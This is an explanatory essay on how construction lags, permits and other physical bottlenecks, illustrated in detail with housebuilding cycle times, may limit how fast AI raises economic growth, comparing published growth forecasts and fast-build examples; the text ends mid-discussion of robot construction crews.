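# How production cycles in housebuilding and other physical industries limit the speed at which AI can transform the economy

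## Why might slow building limit how fast AI changes the economy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already writes software, drafts contracts and proves theorems faster than people do, and some of the people who build it expect economies to grow several times as fast as they do today. Economists usually measure growth as the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, after inflation. In the United States, it is a little over 2 percent. Much of what an economy produces is physical or depends on physical things, such as homes, power lines, factories and the data centres that run AI. These take time to build, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how much that limits the speed at which AI can transform the economy.

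The claim that slow building greatly limits how fast AI changes the economy combines three observations. Some physical steps cannot go faster than the materials allow; concrete, for example, has to harden before it can carry a load. Work must legally stop at certain points until someone grants a permit or a court rules. And a new technology has to wait for its first customers, who may want to see it working elsewhere before they pay for it. Removing one of these delays leaves the others in place, so a better material would not speed up a permit.

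### The terms, in a small workshop

A joiner who makes tables to order runs into most of these delays. Drawing a table takes 2 days. The order then waits 10 days for the workshop's only bench to come free, and the joiner spends 3 days there cutting and gluing. Meanwhile, a smith uses the finished drawing to make the metal legs, which takes 8 days. Fitting the legs and varnishing take 1 day, the varnish dries for 3, and delivery takes 1. The table's *production cycle*, the whole sequence from deciding to make something to having it in use, including the waiting, is therefore 20 days.

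Half of the cycle is *queue time*, when nobody works on the order because it is waiting for a person, a part or a decision. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time the job can take. Here it runs through the drawing, the bench work, the varnishing and the delivery. The smith's work is not on it, so getting the legs a week sooner would not make the job finish any earlier.

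Suppose the joiner now buys a program that draws tables instantly. The cycle falls from 20 days to 18, but output does not rise, because each table occupies the bench for 3 days and the workshop can still finish only one table every 3 days. The bench is the *bottleneck*, the step that sets the speed of the whole process, so speeding up any other step adds little. Adding benches would help more. But if the extra benches removed the queue and drawing still took 2 days, the cycle would fall to 15 days rather than 10, because the smith's 8 days would then be on the critical path.

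Building a new bench also takes time. If the joiner pays for the timber in March and makes the first table on the bench in May, those two months are the *construction lag*, the time between committing resources to a building or machine and its first useful output. If the law requires an inspector to approve a spray booth before anyone switches it on, the wait adds queue time. Tables made from an unfamiliar composite may sit unsold until a café orders a set. That sale is the *first contract*, the first sale of a new technology to a paying customer for real use rather than a trial or demonstration.

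A long production cycle doesn't necessarily mean low output. A workshop that expanded from one bench to ten, with enough joiners, could deliver ten times as many tables, but each customer would still have to wait for the varnish to dry.

### Rules, institutions and people

In the January 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado argued early on that the bottlenecks are ones software cannot remove. Dourado considers industries one by one, reasoning that only large ones can much affect the whole economy. In housing, the biggest driver of cost in major cities is land-use policy, which local politics decides. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline, transmission line or mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the federal government at the time opposed cutting cargo train crews by even one person, and the United States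 had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Media is the only industry Dourado is sure AI will disrupt, and it makes up perhaps 2 percent of world GDP.

Computers, the internet and smartphones changed daily life, yet American productivity grew very slowly in the smartphone years. Dourado expects AI to follow the same pattern unless people do the political work of changing the rules.

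It is unclear how much the internet precedent proves, because the internet could not do physical construction work. Dourado is sceptical about construction robots ("I am not seeing it") but gives no cost figures, and he invites readers to prove him wrong. He also recalls watching an online video in 1998, at about one frame per second, and concluding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he maintains that he would have been right to say it would not add much to economic growth.

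Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, puts less weight on law and more on people. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the constraint would be the rate at which the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, just as a joiner with one bench is limited by the bench however fast the drawings arrive. Slow adopters, workers who dislike AI and energy shortages also act as constraints. Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the weakest performer in some kinds of work sets the level of the whole team, and in a team of people and very capable AIs, the weakest performers will be the people. He also points to cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy, which they do all the more as AI makes the faster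 sectors more efficient.

Cowen's remaining reasons come from history and markets. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to spread faster than that but slower than its builders think. American growth has stayed near 2 percent through enormous changes in technology, and asset prices do not point to a rapid transformation either. He estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, which he calls "very much a guess". He gave a similar estimate in June 2026, in a keynote posted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), where he described growth rising from roughly 2 to 2.5 percent.

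The drug example seems the most solid of these, because it involves a specific step and an institution that controls it. Cowen admits he cannot explain why past growth was steady, and all the evidence for that steadiness comes from centuries when production needed human workers. The O-ring argument also holds only while people remain in the team.

The opposing view assumes *full automation*, meaning that machines can do every task in production that people now do. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth is then limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction lags.

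### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its present size after *n* years, so its *doubling time*, the number of years it takes to double in size, is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). For low rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth, in about 7 years at 10 percent, in 2.6 years at 30 percent, and in one year at 100 percent.

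In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to decide first how much richer they expect the economy to be in 15 years, then work out the annual growth rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year (2^(1/15) = 1.047). Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent a year (10^(1/15) = 1.166), and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. Even 4.7 percent is more than twice the current American rate, at which the economy would take 35 years to double.

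If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach any such target. If the economy grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent. Cowen's half a percentage point of extra annual growth is small by comparison. After 30 years, it would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be, a gain equal to seven or eight years of ordinary growth.

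### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Official forecasts show growth staying on trend for the next year or two. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the United States to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, Kurtenbach (2026) reported in October in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. But in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

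*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 longer-term estimates published since 2023. Several of the low ones use a method that Daron Acemoglu introduced in 2024, which multiplies three fractions: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those that firms will find it profitable to automate, and the saving on each. An IMF study of Europe used 19.9, 23 and 27 percent. Multiplying three such fractions almost guarantees a small result, and the method leaves out new goods and most later improvement in AI.

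GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, is at the top of the collection. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents it as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. GATE's default settings produce growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, sets out three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year, even though the model leaves out advances in robotics. This challenges the view that fast growth must wait for fast building. But the model also partly supports that view,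 because physical tasks still hold research back, so faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on opinion, a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave one forecast of the growth they expected and another assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that "rapid" scenario a 14 percent chance. The table also includes a forecast by the economist Gad Levanon, from EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

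| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon, Penn Wharton Budget Model | Sept 2025 | US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 (about 0.15 points a year) | Cunningham |
| Misch and colleagues, IMF | April 2025 | Europe: 0.2 points a year extra | Cunningham |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, European Central Bank | March 2025 | Euro area: about 0.3 points a year extra | Cunningham |
| Cowen | Feb 2025 | 0.5 points a year extra | Cowen |
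| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD | June 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year extra in countries such as the US and UK | Cunningham |
| Survey medians | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | US growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030; 3.3 to 3.7% in the rapid scenario, and 3.5 to 5.3% by 2050 | Karger and colleagues |
| Levanon | Nov 2026 | US growth of 3 to 4% a year through 2031, without a recession | EconoTimes |
| Moll and Imas | Sept 2026 | 4 to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | Moll and Imas |
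| Korinek and colleagues | Sept 2026 | US GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32% higher by 2030 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Growth of perhaps 10 to 15% a year | Moll and Imas |
| Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI | March 2025 | World growth of 30% a year by 2035 | Cunningham |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 2026 | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s | Moll and Imas |

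Moll and Imas take Douglas's remark to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though it could also mean doublings several years apart. They have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033.

Cunningham attributes most of the spread in forecasts to differing views of how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents and found that most of the long-run disagreement was instead about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Building times are part of that disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some economists gave low forecasts partly because power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build.

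### Delays and ceilings

A *delay* postpones a gain, as when the inspector takes three months to approve the joiner's new bench. A *ceiling* limits the gain's size, as a licence would if it allowed the workshop only 50 tables a year, however many benches it had.

Forecasts often include both a ceiling on the gain from AI and a delay in reaching it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites a calculation, covering all cognitive labour, in which total GDP rises by at most 19 percent over a few decades. The next table compares a gain of that size, spread evenly over 20 years, with an economy in which AI lifts growth to 10 percent a year, but only after five years. Both economies would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year, and today's output is set to 1.

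| Years from now | No AI effect | 10% growth at once | 10% growth after five years | 19% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 1.53 |
| 30 | 1.81 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 2.16 |

The economy with the ceiling is ahead after five years, but after 30 years it is less than a fifth the size of the delayed one, which by then trails the undelayed economy by only about four years. Early data therefore cannot show which case holds. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears small so far, as one would expect early in either case.

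Several of the apparent opponents are arguing about timing. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, and that this delays the large gains. In one paper in this tradition, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable after 2100. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes these figures as typical of the gap between the camps, but they still describe a delay, though a very long one. Binder accepts that the technology will take time to spread but thinks a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

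Dourado's rules are harder to classify as a cap or a delay. A zoning law caps the number of homes while it is in force, but if a council repeals it, the law will only have delayed building. Binder expects competition to force such changes, because if a state refuses the robots, companies will build their factories in a neighboring one. That is more plausible for factories, which can move, than for homes in a city where people already want to live.

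Where machines build the factories that make the next machines, a construction lag recurs in every round, so it lowers the growth rate as well as delaying the start of growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives this as a reason to expect physical production to accelerate more slowly than AI does. Developers can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as they have trained it, while robots that make robots need time to build each generation. The lag makes each doubling take longer but doesn't limit the number of doublings.

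## How long does it take to build a house, and where does the time go?

The average single-family house completed in the United States in 2025 took 8.8 months to build, counting from the permit. The figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey that records three dates for each building: *authorization*, when the local government issues the permit; *start*, when the builder breaks ground; and *completion*, when the builder finishes. *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025*, an analysis by the National Association of Home Builders, divides the 8.8 months into 1.4 from authorization to start and 7.4 from start to completion.

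The average time to build a single-family house in the US, including the wait to start, was about 7.2 months in 2015. It peaked at 10.1 months in 2023, when houses waited 1.5 months to start and then took a record 8.6 months to finish, according to Calculated Risk's *Housing Starts*. It fell to 9.1 months in 2024, according to NAHB's *Single-Family Homes Are Built Faster in 2024* (2025). Much of the rise and fall came from waiting for parts. A major window supplier told Calculated Risk that it was quoting 26 weeks for delivery in early 2023 and 4 to 5 weeks in 2024. NAHB tentatively suggests that stricter regulation and a shortage of skilled workers explain why houses still take longer to build than in 2015.

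Average building times differ widely by type of builder. The 2023 figures for each type come from an NAHB analysis reprinted by HBA Denver, a local builders' association.

| Who builds the house | Months from permit to completion, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company building for sale | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Contractor hired by the landowner | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Company building to rent out | 12.2 | 12.4 |
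| Owner | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| All | 10.1 | 8.8 |

Companies building for sale made most of the improvement, and they take about half as long as owners who build for themselves. Unusual designs explain some of that gap, but floor area explains little. Houses from 1,200 to 3,999 square feet take about 9 months, and only those above 4,000 take clearly longer.

Region matters more. The average time from permit to completion was 7.6 months in the South Atlantic states and 13.5 in New England. The wait between permit and start varies by region only from 1 to 1.8 months, so at least five months of the roughly six-month gap arise after construction starts. The figures do not show how much of the gap is due to winter weather, local rules or the kind of builder.

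Some large companies already build much faster than the national average. Lennar (2026), one of the largest American homebuilders, reported a record low cycle time of 121 days, or about four months, in the second quarter of 2026, down from 132 days a year earlier. Builders define cycle time for themselves, so Lennar's number is only loosely comparable with the Census figures.

### Apartments and factories

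Apartment buildings took 16.5 months from start to completion in 2025 and 18.9 months from permit to completion, according to NAHB's *Shorter Apartment Construction Time in 2025*. Buildings with two to four homes took 14.9 months from permit to completion, and those with 20 or more took 21.7 months.

The largest private projects take more than two years on average after ground-breaking. Among private nonresidential projects completed in 2024 and 2025 that cost $100 million or more, the average was 28.2 months overall and 27.7 months for factories, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. Apartment projects in the same price range took 36.3 months, according to the bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Multifamily Construction*.

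Building time rises far more slowly than cost. Nonresidential projects costing between $250,000 and $1 million took 5.8 months. Those costing at least $100 million averaged $206 million, more than 200 times as much, but took only about five times as long. Many crews can work at once on a large site, while a house has room for only a few. Getting a factory running usually takes longer than constructing the building, though, because someone also has to design it, install the machines and get them working.

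### What the Census figures leave out

The largest omission from the 8.8 months is the work done before the permit. Someone has to find land, get permission to put houses on it, design them and often lay roads and sewers, which together can take years.

The Census Bureau's measure of construction time also leaves out any wait between completion and use. It counts a house as complete once the finished flooring is in, or when people move in if that happens first. The house may still lack final approval or a buyer. Of the houses that companies built for sale and completed in 2025, 31.5 percent sold after completion, up from 27.0 percent a year earlier, and another 8.3 percent were still unsold when the Census Bureau asked. A production cycle runs until the product is in use, so it includes the time a finished house sits empty.

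The survey covers only places that issue building permits, and it records months rather than days. The Census Bureau's *Length of Time* counts the wait between permit and groundbreaking as zero if both happen in the same month, and as a full month if construction starts the following month, even if only a few days passed. Some places let builders break ground before the final permit, which produces a negative wait. This rounding matters more for the 1.4-month wait than for the 7.4 months of construction.

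A project also enters the average only in the year builders finish it. After the housing bubble of the 2000s, builders paused many projects for several years, and the average rose when they completed them. The 2025 figures therefore partly reflect conditions in 2024.

### England

British statistics use similar dates. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts a home as started when work begins on the foundation and as completed when it is ready to live in or receives a completion certificate. The government does not regularly publish the average time a home takes between the two. According to official figures in Hansard (1970), the record of Parliament, private homes in Great Britain took an estimated 13.4 months from start to completion in March 1970, up from 9.8 in 1964. Public homes took an estimated 16.9 months, up from 15.3.

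More recent figures describe whole developments. The economist Henry Overman (2013), in *Time to Build*, cites averages for England and Wales of 10 months from permission to start and 15 months from start to completion. That is far longer than the American average, but the British figure measures the time until the last home in a development is complete, while the American figure measures each house or building separately. Overman concludes that the comparison mainly shows that British builders are slow to start.

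*Timelining the Pipeline* (Parker, Dobson and Lyon, 2025), a study for the countryside charity CPRE, followed one development of about 400 homes in Buckinghamshire. It took around 15 years, including about 125 months from the first planning application to completion. The study also summarises a 2018 government review of very large sites by the former minister Oliver Letwin. On those sites, it took developers 33 months to get from the first application to detailed permission, another 9 months to start building, and a further 163 months to complete the last home.

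Those 163 months are a poor measure of how long a house takes to build. Letwin concluded that the main limit on the pace of building was how quickly the local market could absorb large numbers of similar homes. A developer who releases homes faster than that has to cut prices. Faster construction would therefore not complete such a site much sooner, unless it also lowered costs enough for the developer to accept lower prices, or the developer offered a wider range of homes.

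### The build, step by step

Large American builders typically hire other firms to do all the physical work. In *Cycle-Time Contributions of Hyperspecialization and Time-Gating Strategies in US Residential Construction*, Walsh, Sawhney and Bashford studied such builders around Phoenix, Arizona, in the early 2000s. Each house needed 30 to 40 subcontractors, who between them carried out 100 to 150 separate activities.

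**Ground works** come first, once the builder has a permit and a surveyor has marked the boundaries. A crew may need only a few days to clear and level the land, but the builder also has to wait for an excavator, for utility companies to mark buried lines and for dry weather.

**The foundation** needs level ground. *Process Mapping of Residential Foundation Slab Construction Processes* (Bashford, Sawhney and colleagues, 2002) maps the steps for a common Phoenix design. The concrete contractor marks the outline, digs a trench and places steel in it. After an inspection, the crew pours the footing, the strip of concrete that carries the walls. They then set up forms (moulds) for a low wall on top of it, wait for another inspection, pour the wall and remove the forms. Next, crews dig trenches for utilities, lay pipes and electrical conduit, and put fine soil around the pipes to protect them.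 After filling and levelling the ground, they prepare the slab, treat the soil against termites, wait for a last inspection and pour the concrete.

The sequence took about 19 working days. Walsh and colleagues checked it with time-lapse photographs, most of which showed nobody working. During the foundation stage, work filled only about 25 percent of the elapsed working time, and the rest was waiting.

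The main cause was that builders scheduled at least one whole day for each activity, because they could not know what time a crew would arrive. Spreading protective soil around the pipes took less than an hour with a machine, and each inspection took minutes, yet each of these tasks had its own day. At one day each, 100 to 150 activities in sequence would take 20 to 30 working weeks, or about 5 to 7 months. That is close to the national average for the construction phase, although in practice some activities overlap and others take several days.

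Walsh and colleagues then simulated the foundation stage with overnight waits only before the removal of forms, and its length fell from 22 days to 11. The work itself took about five and a half days in both cases, so the whole gain came from less waiting. Bashford and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 19 working days to 13, by combining and reordering tasks without changing the inspections.

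Phoenix builders had tried booking crews by the half-day but could not keep it up. Site managers had to make more phone calls and visit the houses more often, and they were working largely from paper. Software could take over much of that work, but builders had even less influence over inspectors' schedules than over subcontractors'.

**The frame** can go up once the slab is strong enough, though the builder may also have to wait for lumber, wall panels or trusses (the triangular frames that hold up the roof). Unlike the other stages, framing involves little waiting once it starts, because one crew usually works continuously for several days.

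Mistakes from earlier stages often come to light during framing. OBrien, Wakefield and Beliveau watched framing crews at four builders for *Industrializing the Residential Construction Site* (2002), and recorded wall panels that did not fit crooked foundations and pipes that came up in the wrong place. A site manager might have to coordinate up to half a dozen specialists to fix one conflict. Five of the six types of error they found came from faulty or missed information, such as an outdated drawing or an overlooked note. Better checking in the office could prevent many of those errors, but preventing the sixth type, imprecise installation, requires better work on the site.

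**The roof** can go on once the frame is up. Roofers cover the trusses with boards, a waterproof layer and usually shingles, and other crews fit the windows and outside doors. Wind and rain can stop the work, and a late window delivery delays everything that must stay dry. Once the house is weathertight, crews can usually do outside jobs such as the siding and driveway while others work indoors, so these jobs don't add to the total build time.

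**Pipes and wiring** go into the open walls. Plumbers and heating-duct installers generally go before electricians, because wires are easier to route around obstacles than pipes are. Each trade may need only a few days, but work stops until the next one arrives.

**Inspection** has to come next, while the inspector can still see inside the walls. If the house fails, the builder must find the cause, call back the right subcontractor and book another visit. If each step takes a day, a small fault can delay the work by most of a week.

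**Insulation** follows, usually in a day or two, and some places require another inspection before anyone covers it.

**Wallboard** closes the walls. One crew screws the boards in place, then another tapes the joints and applies about three coats of joint compound, a paste that hides the seams. Each coat has to dry before the next goes on.

**Finishes** include doors and trim, paint, cabinets, flooring, lights and taps. Many trades need the same small rooms, and a painter cannot easily work around someone cutting tiles. Cabinets and other items the buyer chose late may also hold up the work.

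**Final approval** requires working plumbing, power, heating and safety equipment. An inspector visits, and the building department issues a certificate that allows people to move in. The visit is short, but any correction requires another one.

### Curing and drying

Concrete cures through a chemical reaction with water. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, but ordinary concrete reaches roughly two-thirds of that strength in the first week. A wooden frame is light, so framers do not have to wait 28 days. The table gives usual times in mild, dry conditions; cold or damp weather lengthens most of them.

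| Material | Usual wait | What has to wait | Days on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete footing and low wall | About 1 day each | Removing the forms and building on top | 2 |
| Concrete slab | 3 to 7 days | Framing | 7 |
| Joint compound, three coats | About 24 hours a coat | Painting | 3 |
| Water-based paint | About 4 hours a coat | The next coat | 1 |
| Tile mortar | About 24 hours | Filling the gaps between tiles | 1 |

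Even with the longer time for the slab, these waits add up to about 14 days, or 6 percent of a 7.4-month construction phase. Some of them are avoidable. Fast-setting joint compounds, for example, harden in 20 to 90 minutes, although they are harder to sand. The chemistry of materials therefore limits how fast a house can be built, but it explains very little of the current average construction time.

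Moisture in the concrete slab can matter more in a fast build. A common rule of thumb is to let the slab dry for a month per inch of thickness before laying wood or another floor that moisture can damage, so a four-inch slab would need about four months. At the average pace of building, much of this drying happens while other work continues. A builder who wanted to finish in four months or less might need a sealer, a faster-drying concrete or a different floor.

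### How much work is in a house?

Construction estimating guides, which list the labour each task needs, imply about 86.5 hours of work per 100 square feet of house, according to Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*. A 2,400-square-foot house therefore needs

24 × 86.5 ≈ 2,080 hours.

A construction phase of 7.4 months lasts about 225 calendar days. Spread evenly over those days, the 2,080 hours of work come to about nine hours a day, or roughly one person on site. Spread over only the 160 or so weekdays, they come to 13 hours a day, still less than two people would work in full shifts.

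Most crews are larger than that, so the house must stand empty on many days. If the crew always had three people working eight-hour days, they would finish in about 87 days of work, and the house would be empty on nearly half the weekdays. A crew of four would take 65 days, leaving it empty on about 60 percent of weekdays. In Pro Builder's *7 Steps to Building Homes Faster and Reducing Cycle Time*, the consultant Mark Hodges estimates that a house stands empty for at least 90 days of a typical 180-day build. His estimate is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but a three-person crew would leave the house empty for almost the same number of days, counting weekends.

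The calculation gives only a rough estimate of queue time. Some of the days when nobody is working are needed for curing and drying, so they don't count as queueing. The estimating guides describe standard tasks and may miss the hours crews spend correcting mistakes. The total also leaves out most of the labour in factories that make windows and trusses. Because the calculation uses an average, it doesn't show how work varies between a day with eight framers and a week with nobody on site.

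History supports the conclusion that the length of a build depends more on waiting than on work. The labour needed has barely changed in sixty years. Potter cites a government study that found 85 hours of labour per 100 square feet in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Building times have changed much more. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a typical house took six to nine months to build in 1933. Walsh and colleagues report that two to three months was common in the 1970s and early 1980s, and six to eight months by the early 2000s. Houses became larger and more complicated over that period, but Walsh and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the whole increase.

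Cutting the waiting time would not by itself produce more houses. The number under construction equals the number completed each year multiplied by the years each one takes, a relation called Little's law. Potter puts American output at about 1 million single-family homes a year, so at 7.4 months each, about 617,000 are under construction at any moment. Halving the time would halve that number and free some of the money tied up in unfinished houses, but building 1 million homes would still take about 2 billion hours of labour. To raise output much, builders would need more workers, or robots and methods that cut the hours per house.

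### Amdahl's law and the average house

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same arithmetic applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

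times as fast. For the average house, the wait between permit and start is 1.4 of 8.8 months, so *p* is 0.16. Removing the wait entirely makes *s* infinite, and the result is 1 / (1 − 0.16), or 1.19.

| Change | Months from permit to completion | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 1 |
| No wait between permit and start | 7.4 | 1.19 |
| Construction phase halved | 5.1 | 1.73 |
| Both | 3.7 | 2.38 |
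| Instant work, if work is a quarter of the construction phase | 7.0 | 1.27 |
| Instant work, if work is half of the construction phase | 5.1 | 1.73 |

Halving the construction phase saves 3.7 months, more than two and a half times as much as removing the wait before it. The last two rows show what would happen if workers or machines finished every task instantly but still waited as long as people do now for the next crew, part or inspector. In one row, work takes up a quarter of the time, as it did for the Phoenix foundations. That is probably too low for the whole house, because framing is more continuous. In the other, work takes up half the time, which is closer to Hodges's estimate. In both cases, the process would be less than twice as fast.

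A robot team that could do every trade would save more time than those rows suggest, because it would not have to wait for one subcontractor after another. It would still have to wait for deliveries, curing and inspections. Builders have occasionally finished houses in days by planning for all of these in advance, so the average house takes far longer to build than is physically necessary.

Time saved on site is a smaller share of the total when the total includes the time before the permit. If a developer needed two years to get the permit, the whole process would take 32.8 months. Halving the construction phase would cut that total to 29.1 months, making the process only 1.13 times as fast.

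## How fast could a house be built, and why is it rarely built that fast?

In a competition in the early 1980s, builders put up an ordinary wood-framed house in under three hours. It met the building code and used no sections made off site. The engineer Austin Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, argues from this that the usual pace of housebuilding depends on economics and hardly at all on building methods. But the three hours don't include the months that people from every trade spent designing the house and working out the order of the tasks. Because of this planning, every crew was already on site when its turn came, so there was no wait between one trade and the next.

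Having everyone ready takes a huge crew. A house that needs 1,500 hours of labour, the low end of Vernon's range for a modern one, would take 500 people working nonstop for three hours. In practice, many of the competitors worked for only a few minutes and stood waiting until then. A commercial builder would have to pay them for the time they spent waiting, and would also have to find about fifty plumbers for the same morning.

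### Towers, a car factory and wartime ships

The Chinese company Broad Sustainable Building put up Mini Sky City, a 57-storey tower in Changsha, in 19 working days. It first spent four and a half months making the 2,736 modules, according to Business Insider's *Amazing time-lapse video shows Chinese firm building a 57-story skyscraper*. Workers assembled 20 floors in 2014 and the other 37 between 31 January and 17 February 2015. The count started after the foundation was in place and stopped when the tower reached full height, with only half of it clad, according to Morby's *Chinese top-out 57-floor tower in 19 days*. Making and assembling the modules took about five months, excluding the long break between the two periods of assembly.

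That is still very fast, since a skyscraper can take five years or more, according to Broad's chairman, Zhang Yue, in McKinsey's *How to build a skyscraper in two weeks* (2014). Broad's factory workers fit the pipes, wiring and ducts into each floor module, so the trades do not have to follow one another up the tower. The factory stood next to the site, according to Construction Management, and a workforce of 1,200 (The Irish Times, *Skyscraper 57 storeys tall built in 19 days in Chinese city*) worked around the clock.

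Broad had less success with approvals. It planned Mini Sky City at 97 storeys but had to cut the height because of a nearby airport. For the 220-storey Sky City, it budgeted 9 billion yuan and planned to use 3,000 workers on site for three months and 20,000 in factories for four, according to South China Morning Post's *Application to build world's tallest building in China not yet approved*. That is 9,000 worker-months on site and 80,000 in factories, so a film of the assembly would have shown only about a tenth of the labour. Broad never built the tower. Construction stopped within a week of the ground-breaking in July 2013, reportedly because the company had not completed the required procedures (Cole, 2013, *Construction Halted on World’s Tallest Building Project in Changsha*).

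More recent projects have needed less preparation. According to ECOticias, Broad says it made the modules for a 16-storey block in Abu Dhabi in 30 days and installed them in 96 hours. Global Construction Review reports the company's claim that its newer steel system costs less than an ordinary steel building.

Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 working days, or about eight months, from permits to a finished plant. Large American factories take more than two years on average, even counting only from ground-breaking. Tesla broke ground in January 2019, began trial production in October and delivered the first cars at the end of December. It had done much of the preparation earlier. It agreed the project with the city in July 2018, bought the land that October, and installed a simpler version of a production line that it had already spent about two years getting to work in California. The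 city government wanted the factory and hurried the approvals, a wait that Broad could not avoid. Tesla also reported that the plant cost about 65 percent less per car of annual capacity than its American lines for the same model.

The best-documented case of a whole industry speeding up is the Liberty ship, an American cargo ship of the Second World War. The US Maritime Commission chose the design because yards could standardize it, and ordered 312 from nine yards in the spring of 1941, according to *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*. The first ships in each yard took more than six months from keel laying to delivery. By late 1943, a ship took 30 days, according to a University of Houston course page.

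Henry Kaiser came to shipbuilding from road construction and brought experienced construction workers with him, as Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* recounts. His yards welded plates instead of riveting them, used interchangeable parts and eventually had their own steel mill. They finished one ship in four and a half days, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, but workers had assembled large sections of it in advance.

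Output per worker on the ships rose by 40 percent a year for three years, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. Building time fell by a factor of six in less time than that. Most ships were therefore built faster only partly because each one needed less labour. Yards also put more people to work on each ship at once and did more of the work before laying the keel. At Calship, one of the largest yards, machinery per worker and the risk of fractures in the ships that endangered the crew rose along with output per worker, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*.

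### Why hurrying rarely pays on a house

A housebuilder gains much less from finishing early than a car factory or a navy at war. A factory designed for 150,000 cars a year gains 12,500 cars by opening a month early, and a navy gains a month of cargo from a ship delivered a month early. Suppose a company spends $250,000 on a house, evenly over the 7.4 months of an average construction phase, and borrows the money at 8 percent. Its average debt is $125,000, so it pays about $6,200 in interest, which is the most interest it could save by building faster. Paying time and a half for all 2,080 hours of labour, at a normal rate of $30 an hour, would add $31,200.

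These are round numbers, and they leave out some benefits of speed, such as spreading a company's overheads over more houses a year. But the gap is wide enough to explain why builders let houses sit unfinished until workers are available, rather than pay workers to be on standby.

### A robot crew and a one-day house

Vernon wrote in April 2023 that humanoid robots could change this calculation. Such a robot, which did not yet exist, could work nearly 24 hours a day and switch from a carpentry program to a plumbing program in a moment, so nobody would have to schedule the trades. A hundred of them would do 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work in 15 to 50 hours, and would build the 2,080-hour house in about 21.

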